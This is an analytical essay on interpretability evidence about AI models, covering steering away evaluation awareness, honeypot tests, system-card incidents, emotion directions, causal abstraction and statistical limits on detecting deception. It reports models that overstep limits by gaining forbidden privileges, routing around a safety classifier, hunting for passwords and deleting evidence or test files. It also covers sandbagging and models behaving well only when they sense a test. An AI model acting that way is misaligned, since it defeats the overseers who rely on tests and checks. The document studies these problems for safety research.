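| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | no figure given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength reduced such mentions by less and produced no misaligned actions. This is a better control than removing random directions, as in some of the sentiment studies, because each subtraction changes the activations by the same amount. However, the researchers scaled the contrasting-prompt directions separately, so the random features do not match those in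 size. Random features are also mostly irrelevant to the scenario. Suppressing features for company emails, which are active on many of these prompts, would have tested whether any interference with the model's understanding of the scenario is enough to produce the same effects.

Most directions produced misaligned actions on at most 5% of the honeypots. With 100 prompts, 1% is a single response, and a model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of not misbehaving on any of them. So only the larger effects are clearly different from zero, and the 8–9% is the highest result from 14 attempts.

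In one honeypot, the model learns that a compliance scan will expose its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Ordinarily, it refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files, without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic considers this suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal, but notes that the steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

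### Whether the model behaves well only when tested

If Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well only because it recognised the tests, fully removing that recognition should have made its good behaviour disappear. On the honeypots, the most effective suppression raised misbehaviour close to Sonnet 4's level. On research sabotage, the model had mentioned testing every time before suppression, yet under suppression its misbehaviour rate stayed far below Sonnet 4's. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more under the same suppression, sometimes more than Sonnet 4, which suggests that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on the suppressed directions.

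Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models on certain tests. Some readers concluded that the tests had measured only awareness. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* more cautiously notes that the results do not suggest the model is secretly misaligned. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) adds that the model also improved in situations where it could not tell a test from real use.

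The measured effect could still be too high or too low. It could be too high because a suppressed feature may have other functions. The "fake or suspicious content" feature also promotes the word "fraud", and several scenarios involve falsified records or hidden evidence. Suppressing it may make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing, which would matter just as much outside a test. Anthropic considers it less likely that its directions also encode ethics, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features' top passages seem to concern good or bad behaviour. That argument is stronger for a direction that contrasts "fictional" with "real" than for a feature linked to fraud. Suppression can also push a direction outside its normal range, as clamping did in Claude 3 Sonnet, and may make the model more trusting than it would be with real users.

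The measured effect could be too low because some awareness may survive suppression. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests, and that it still recognizes 60% of tests after suppression. It will then misbehave in 4% of the tests. The experiment would give the same result for a model that treats tests and real use alike but fails to notice fraud in 4% of cases once the researchers suppress the feature.

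Anthropic also checked whether the four features affected behaviour without steering. It took 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned testing. In the rest, the features' activations distinguished misaligned responses from aligned ones only slightly better than chance. This result is consistent with evaluation awareness having a small natural effect, but it leaves most of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

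### Awareness that survives suppression

Anthropic handled the problem differently in its next cards. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it withheld full results from a set of extreme scenarios because the model so often mentioned testing, according to a passage quoted by Willison. Anthropic inferred that the model was probably aware of being tested even when it didn't say so. It investigated evaluation awareness again in the card for Claude Opus 4.5 and reused that card's method in the one for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026).

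For Opus 4.6, the researchers suppressed four directions derived from contrasting prompts. The control directions came from equally simple pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing one direction, which contrasted testing with ordinary conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits. The largest increases were in helping users with harmful requests and in obeying harmful instructions from a developer.

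Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than the tests indicate. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would help prevent misuse in real conversations too. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi writes that this should not be so difficult to test. One could check whether the direction is active when real users attempt misuse, and whether suppressing it then makes the model more compliant.

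In three other tests, on sabotage, framing someone for crimes and blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed. If suppression removed the model's awareness of being tested, this would suggest that Opus 4.6 would behave well even if it thought the scenarios were real. To check whether the awareness had gone, the researchers used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail test and counted a response as aware if the description of any token mentioned an evaluation.

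Suppression almost eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the rate of unspoken awareness stayed fairly high. The model may therefore have behaved well because it still recognised the test. However, the oracle may overestimate this rate, because even rare false alarms add up over 50 tokens. False alarms alone would not explain why suppression reduced the rate, but they could account for much of what remained.

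The same caution applies to a test for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Suppressing awareness and refusal directions did not change Opus 4.6's scores on biology questions. Anthropic interprets this as a lack of evidence for sandbagging. The model may still have been aware of the test, because later layers may have compensated for the change or the model may have had no reason to hide its knowledge.

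Anthropic reported more detailed measurements in the card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). It used an activation verbalizer, another tool that summarises activations in words, and graded the summaries for signs that the model represented the situation as a test. The rate depends heavily on whether one counts turns or conversations. Awareness, mostly unspoken, appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. But 28.7% of conversations contained some unspoken awareness, which is apparently the source of the 29% in hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*. The two figures are compatible, because if each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, a four-turn conversation would have a 27% chance of showing it at least once.

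Only seven of about 2,700 turns of internal programming work showed unspoken awareness of being tested. This control makes it less likely that the tool flags such awareness indiscriminately, although Anthropic notes that false alarms may be more common in high-stakes work.

Suppressing three awareness directions in an early version of Mythos Preview increased cooperation with misuse and had small effects on deception. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of unsteered Opus 4.6. Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, but still called it modest.

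### Features for wrongdoing

The Mythos Preview card also uses internal features to interpret the model's behavior. In one case, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script, and the model planned a way around it. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan. But according to the verbalizer, the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of circumventing a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

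TechRadar reported a more serious case, in which features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. An earlier version of the model had gained forbidden privileges through a configuration file and made its code delete itself afterwards. The verbalizer produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection", but the model wrote in a code comment that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic calls this explanation technically plausible and reports no such cover-ups by the final version. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites the features alongside the actions of earlier versions, although those actions are worrying even without the features.

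Another experiment shows that inferring a feature's role from one intervention can be misleading. The model had been searching a computer's memory for passwords it wasn't supposed to have, while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model stopped and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the action and its badness. A researcher who had only strengthened or only suppressed the feature might have called it a safety feature or a cause of misconduct, respectively.

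A feature can also be missing from the SAE. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file it should have left alone, the verbalizer described thoughts about a grader at roughly 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for graders. They suspect the SAE was too small to learn one. Anyone relying on the SAE alone would have found no sign that the model was considering how someone would score its work.

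The summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for users, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. This is a conclusion about the whole model, and the blocked-permission case suggests why "aware" should be read cautiously. A representation of a broken rule can be active in a model that considers its action justified, or that has only recognised the kind of situation it is in.

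### Emotion representations and the press

Emotion words make this step even easier. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 emotion words. For each emotion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, with characters feeling that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

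The resulting emotion directions respond to more than vocabulary. In prompts that differed only in how much of a painkiller the user had taken, activation along these directions changed as the dose became dangerous. The directions also affect the model's choices. The researchers asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point rise would take an activity from being chosen half the time against a given rival to about 77% of the time.

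Sofroniew and colleagues call this influence on expression and behaviour "functional emotions". They say these may work quite differently from human emotions and do not imply subjective experience. The directions don't persistently track the feelings of any one character, including Claude. If the "desperate" direction is active when a user describes an eviction notice, it may represent the user's desperation rather than Claude's.

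The press article *Anthropic maps 171 emotion-like concepts inside Claude* (Çelebi, 2026) was less precise than the researchers. It said that the representations "function analogously to human emotions", which is close to what the researchers had declined to claim. It also presented 171 as the number of such representations in the model, but the researchers got 171 because they chose 171 words and their method gives one direction for each word.

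*Anthropic Discovers AI Models Have Functional Emotions That Drive Behavior* (Bishop, 2026) applies the findings of a study of one model to AI models in general. Its headline also omits the paper's qualification that "functional" implies nothing about experience. Anthropic is partly responsible for this, because readers can easily take "the model has functional emotions" as a weaker form of "the model has emotions". The researcher Jack Lindsey spoke more exactly of behaviour "routing through the model's representations of these emotions" in a remark to WIRED that Claw Times relays.

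The system cards show that an emotion label may predict little about behavior. Steering an earlier version of Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, while steering it towards frustration and paranoia made it less likely. Anthropic found that the positive emotions reduced the model's deliberation before acting, so a monitor that treated calm as a sign of safety would have been wrong.

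In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports that a feature for panic and anxiety was active when the model wavered between 24 and 48 as the answer to a geometry problem. The model kept calculating 24, but training had wrongly rewarded 48. As it wavered, the model wrote that a demon had possessed it. The same feature was active in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress, so its activation alone would not show that the model was panicked or anxious.

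### Internal evidence and the risk rating

These measurements contribute to Anthropic's assessment of each new model but don't determine it. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are behavioural evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on which both ratings draw, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

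Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. For Mythos 5.2 (November 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) compares the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or higher.

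| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A transcript scores 6 only if the model's awareness of the test is connected to a concrete choice it made. Transcripts in which the model recognised the test but did not act on this knowledge score lower, so total awareness could exceed 43%. The 29% for Mythos Preview had no such requirement, so these figures are not comparable with it.

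In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Mythos 5.2 card, thezvi tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low, but complains that close decisions about risk categories rest on impressions instead of fixed thresholds. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the size or direction of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. A judge who sees a connection between awareness and the model's choice in a transcript has not tested whether the model would have chosen differently without the awareness. A model that refused a harmful request because it suspected a test could score 6 whether it would have refused a real criminal or helped him.

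## Tests for a claim that goes from part to whole

In most of the cases so far, critics used a single check, such as removing a random direction or adding a second dataset. Hu and colleagues propose five principles for getting from a measurement inside a network to an account of how the network produces its behaviour, and each principle addresses a different mistake.

| Principle | Mistake it catches | Example |
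|---|---|---|
| Treat the chosen unit as a hypothesis | assuming that the behaviour is organised at the level where the method found something | a classifier could read sentiment without the sentiment neuron |
| Separate information that is present from information that is used | taking a successful probe as proof that the network relies on the information | the disconnected detector |
| Separate causal relevance from causal role | naming a part's function after one intervention | both strengthening and suppressing Claude's "risky code" feature reduced the password search |
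| Separate roles from organisation | treating a list of parts as an explanation of the whole | the maze network marked the cheese but often went to the corner |
| Look for what stays constant | generalising from one model, SAE or stage of training | a feature linked to confession in one training stage was linked to concealment in the next |

Hu and colleagues add that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. In experiments like Causal Tracing, for example, the outcome can change depending on how researchers corrupt the prompt or score the answer. Hu and colleagues don't expect one study to apply all five principles, but they recommend returning to the first after the last, because the evidence may show that the unit was the wrong part to study. They report no new experiments and base their case for the principles on earlier work on networks and brains.

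### Comparison with a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If it had tested 10,000 places and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 500 would have passed by luck.

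*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most, can still look sensible. Probes can still read information from the activations, and SAEs can still find features that seem to have clear meanings. A random network still processes each word in a consistent way, so its activations for "Paris" differ from those for "bread", and a probe or an SAE can pick up the difference.

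They therefore recommend applying the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (1 + number of copies)

One experiment trained sentiment probes on each layer of BERT and of 20 randomised copies, using 1,000 film-review sentences. The probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the copies. A successful sentiment probe on BERT is therefore poor evidence that training taught BERT about sentiment, since much of the information is already in the words.

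However, 20 copies make a weak test. The lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer fails at the usual 5% level if even one copy matches it. With a standard correction for testing 12 layers, the kind of step missing from the salmon analysis, the test would need at least 239 copies. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a test with more copies might have found a real difference there.

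The kind of randomisation determines what the comparison shows. In a test on place names, Méloux and colleagues kept a model's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The trained model's final layers predicted the places' coordinates better than the randomised layers did, so they had added something to the embeddings. Shuffling the labels instead would test whether a probe is only fitting noise.

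Le and colleagues used an early version of this check when they searched an untrained network for a cat neuron. Méloux and colleagues call the check a very low bar.

### Testing a label by observation and intervention

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether explanations of neurons correctly describe what the neurons respond to, and whether the network uses the neurons as the explanations suggest (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023). Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to write explanations for 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it and correlating the predictions with the real activations. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8.

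On average, only 64% of the phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

The original score missed such errors because it used only ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but its label is "2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random passages contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost never lower the score. Huang and colleagues found this mistake by writing sentences that fitted each label. A researcher could test a deception feature in the same way, using deceptive passages on subjects absent from its top examples.

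An *interchange intervention* tests whether a network uses a neuron by copying the neuron's value from one run of the network into another. Suppose a neuron carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", and the experimenter replaces its activation with the one it has when the prompt contains 2000. If the model uses that neuron for the year, it should answer 2001. If the model still answers 2024, it doesn't rely on that neuron for the year.

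For most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4's explanations picked out had about as much effect as swapping random neurons. Swapping neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron was enough.

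These results count against using a neuron with a failed swap to explain how the model handles years. The neuron's label may still be correct, because the neuron may respond to years reliably while hundreds of others carry the same information. GPT-2 XL is a small model from 2019, and Huang and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to newer architectures.

Even a successful intervention supports only a limited claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a probe predicts from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the change has this effect on the kinds of prompt they tested. They cannot yet say that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal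 or that the change will stop a new jailbreak.

### What happens after a part is removed

An intervention also affects parts that the experimenter did not touch. In an example from Hu and colleagues, suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change disturbs circuits further along, so the immediate loss exaggerates how much the song depends on that region.

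Removing part of a language model can also make that part look less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that later components partly compensate when an attention head is removed, and that the amount of this *self-repair* varies between inputs.

Suppose an attention head adds 4 to the score of the correct word and a later head adds 1. When an experimenter removes the first head, the later one raises its contribution to 3.5, so the total falls from 5 to 3.5, a loss of 1.5. If she instead holds the later head at its original value while removing the first, the loss is 4. The loss of 4 is the right measure of what the first head normally contributes directly, and the loss of 1.5 is the right measure of how much worse the network does without it.

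Self-repair differs from the duplicate-unit circuit, where the second unit carries the signal all along, but in both cases researchers can learn more by comparing several interventions. Hu and colleagues describe such a comparison in mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of a planning area of the brain predicts what it will do. When researchers briefly silenced one half, activity soon returned to its normal pattern. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover before the wait ended. So each half can keep the plan, and the connection between them lets one restore the other. Researchers could not have learned this just from finding that each half "represents the plan".

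### Causal abstraction

Once researchers have a hypothesis about how parts work together, they need a precise way to test it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when a simple model, with a few variables and rules, faithfully describes a complicated network. The researcher first assigns a group of the network's components to each variable, with no component in two groups, and states how to translate the group's activations into a value of the variable. She may leave some components out. The simple model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if this equation holds for every change that she can translate:

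translation of (the network's result after the change) = the simple model's result after the translated change

Suppose the claim is that a network lies about its team in a game whenever lying would help it win. The simple model has two variables, the network's team (Red or Blue) and whether the network has a motive to lie. Its output is the network's own team if there is no motive and the other team if there is one. A rival hypothesis is that the network always says "Red".

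In prompt 1, the player is on the Red team and has no motive to lie. In prompt 2, the player is on the Blue team and has one. Both hypotheses predict the answer "Red" to both prompts. The researcher then reruns prompt 1 with some activations copied from prompt 2.

| Activations copied from prompt 2 | Prediction if the model lies when it helps | Prediction if it always says "Red" |
|---|---|---|
| Team | "Blue" | "Red" |
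| Motive | "Blue" | "Red" |
| Team and motive | "Red" | "Red" |

More prompts could also separate these two hypotheses, but the swaps test whether the chosen components represent the team and the motive, and whether the network combines them according to the rule. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. With two possible answers, a score near 50% may be no better than chance.

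This claim is about the whole network, and an experiment can refute it. It also states how the parts combine to produce the answer, a premise missing from an argument based on a single "deception feature". Like the Secret Agenda game, it does not settle whether the answer is a lie in the ordinary sense.

The groups need not consist of whole neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two middle units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both. A researcher could run the network on inputs 0 and 1, but replace the first unit's value with its value from a run on inputs 1 and 1. If that unit carried the first input, the output would change to 1. It stays at 0 because the two units now hold a combination of values that no pair of inputs can produce. Swapping the values along the rotated direction for the first input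 does change the output to 1. A neuron can therefore fail the test because the researcher chose the wrong axes.

Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every part of a network exactly, which nobody can do with an economy or the weather. Researchers can therefore test claims about networks unusually strictly. But competing hypotheses may still pass the same tests.

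### Several explanations for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for such rivals in a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, the same function as the toy circuits. One way to compute this function is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

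| Inputs A, B | At least one is 1 | Not both are 1 | Output if both hold | Only B is 1 | Only A is 1 | Output if either holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | yes | 0 | no | no | 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | yes | 1 | yes | no | 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | 1 | no | yes | 1 |
| 1, 1 | yes | no | 0 | no | no | 0 |

The two methods give the same outputs but calculate different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tested both on the same trained network with interchange interventions, and both achieved perfect accuracy. They found 159 ways of matching one method or the other to the network's neurons.

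A search in the other direction, for parts of the network that could compute the function alone, found 85 such circuits. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not reliably narrow them to one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four functions, which suggests that varied tasks can rule out some of them.

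These are toy networks, and the exclusive-or function has only four combinations of inputs, so few observations can separate one explanation from another. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ. But they also found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. This count applies to the whole network only if its earlier layers also contain a valid circuit, which the researchers could not check.

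Having several explanations is harmless if they all make the same predictions about everything a researcher wants to know. She can test every combination of inputs to the exclusive-or function, but she can't test a language model on every prompt. In their later paper on dead salmon, Méloux and colleagues warn that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can make different predictions about new data. A researcher with a successful explanation should therefore look for a rival, and then for a prompt on which the two predictions differ.

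### Features that change and subspaces that persist

SAE features are also not unique, partly because of how SAEs learn. Suppose a model represents French text and legal text with two perpendicular directions, and both are active at strength 1 on a French contract. An SAE can reconstruct the activations with one feature for each direction, for a total activation of 2. It can also use a single feature for French legal text that points diagonally between them. If every direction has length 1, this feature needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is identical, so a penalty on total activation favours the merged feature if the SAE has enough features to include it.

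All three directions lie in one plane, so two SAEs could find different features that still occupy that plane. Hu and colleagues report supporting evidence from two papers. They cite Leask and colleagues (2025) for the finding that SAE features are not a unique way of dividing up a model's activity. They cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) for the finding that individual features can vary between separately trained SAEs while the *subspaces* they occupy (planes or their equivalents in more dimensions) stay reproducible.

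Someone who reports a deception feature should therefore train a second SAE on the same model. If the feature disappears but activity in the same subspace still predicts and affects deceptive replies, the claim should be about the subspace. Hu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to circuits, citing studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes, even when different components carried it out. A claim about the algorithm can then hold for several models, even though a claim about a particular attention head may not hold for a later version of the same model.

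### Top-down and bottom-up research

All these checks begin with parts of a network, and some researchers think that is the wrong place to start. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised mechanistic interpretability as reductionist and argued for studying AI systems from the top down. This means starting with the behaviour of the whole system and patterns across many components, much as weather forecasters work with pressure and temperature instead of individual molecules.

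Some of the evidence above supports them. Huang and colleagues had to change hundreds of neurons to affect simple answers about numbers or places, and even a network with six hidden neurons had tens of thousands of acceptable explanations. Measuring behaviour is simpler in one important respect because, as the dead-salmon paper notes, the question of how well a model performs on a specified set of tasks has a single answer. Someone who wants to know how often a model deceives its users can count deceptive replies without first deciding which features are real.

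In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the charge of reductionism, arguing that one mechanism can be nested inside another. A biologist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step in explaining how an animal moves, and then explain the firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell. Neither explanation is more real than the other. On this view, researchers can study a circuit without claiming that only its smallest parts matter. The view also doesn't require one correct way to divide a network, so it matters less that SAEs of different sizes find different features. The best division depends on whether the aim is to control a model, predict it or detect deception.

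They also think that the contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour is misleading. Researchers can use odd failures and unexpected answers to identify what needs explaining and to help them choose between possible mechanisms. Wang and colleagues, for example, started from the behaviour of whole misaligned models and then looked for features that had changed.

This is a good answer to the charge that mechanistic research is reductionist in principle, but a weaker one to the practical worry that explaining a large model part by part may take too long or never succeed. The main argument for continuing this research, which also motivated Anthropic's suppression experiments, is that a model's behaviour in tests may not show whether it is honest in general or only when it recognises a test.

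### What no detections among 3,000 replies can show

Sampling can put an upper limit on how often a model deceives people, even if the detector misses many cases. Suppose that researchers collect 3,000 replies and that a detector catches 40% of the deceptive ones. If a proportion p of the model's replies is deceptive, the probability that any one reply is both deceptive and detected is 0.4p. The probability of no detections at all is

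(1 − 0.4p)³⁰⁰⁰

The 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05, which is about 0.0025, or 0.25%. At that rate, the sample would contain an average of 7.5 deceptive replies, and the detector would catch an average of three, but about one time in twenty it would catch none. A sample with no detections therefore doesn't rule out deception, and the model could still give about 2,500 deceptive replies in every million.

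The table shows the highest rate compatible with no detections at 95% confidence. More replies or a better detector would lower this limit.

| Share of deceptive replies detected | 3,000 replies | 30,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 40% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

The calculation assumes that the replies are independent and that the detection rate is known. If the 40% estimate came from a test in which the detector caught 20 of 50 known lies, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 28%, which would raise the limit to about 0.36%. The known lies also have to resemble the ones the model might tell. A detector that catches 40% of lies about games may catch none about a model's own mistakes, in which case the sample sets no limit on how common lies about mistakes are.

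The limit also applies only to situations like the ones the researchers sampled. Suppose a model deceives its users only when it can hide a serious error, and such an opportunity arises in one conversation out of 100,000. If each of the 3,000 replies comes from a different conversation, there is a 97% chance that the sample contains no such opportunity, so the model could lie every time one arose and still pass. If the model can also detect when researchers are testing it, even a much larger sample of test conversations may not show what it does with real users.
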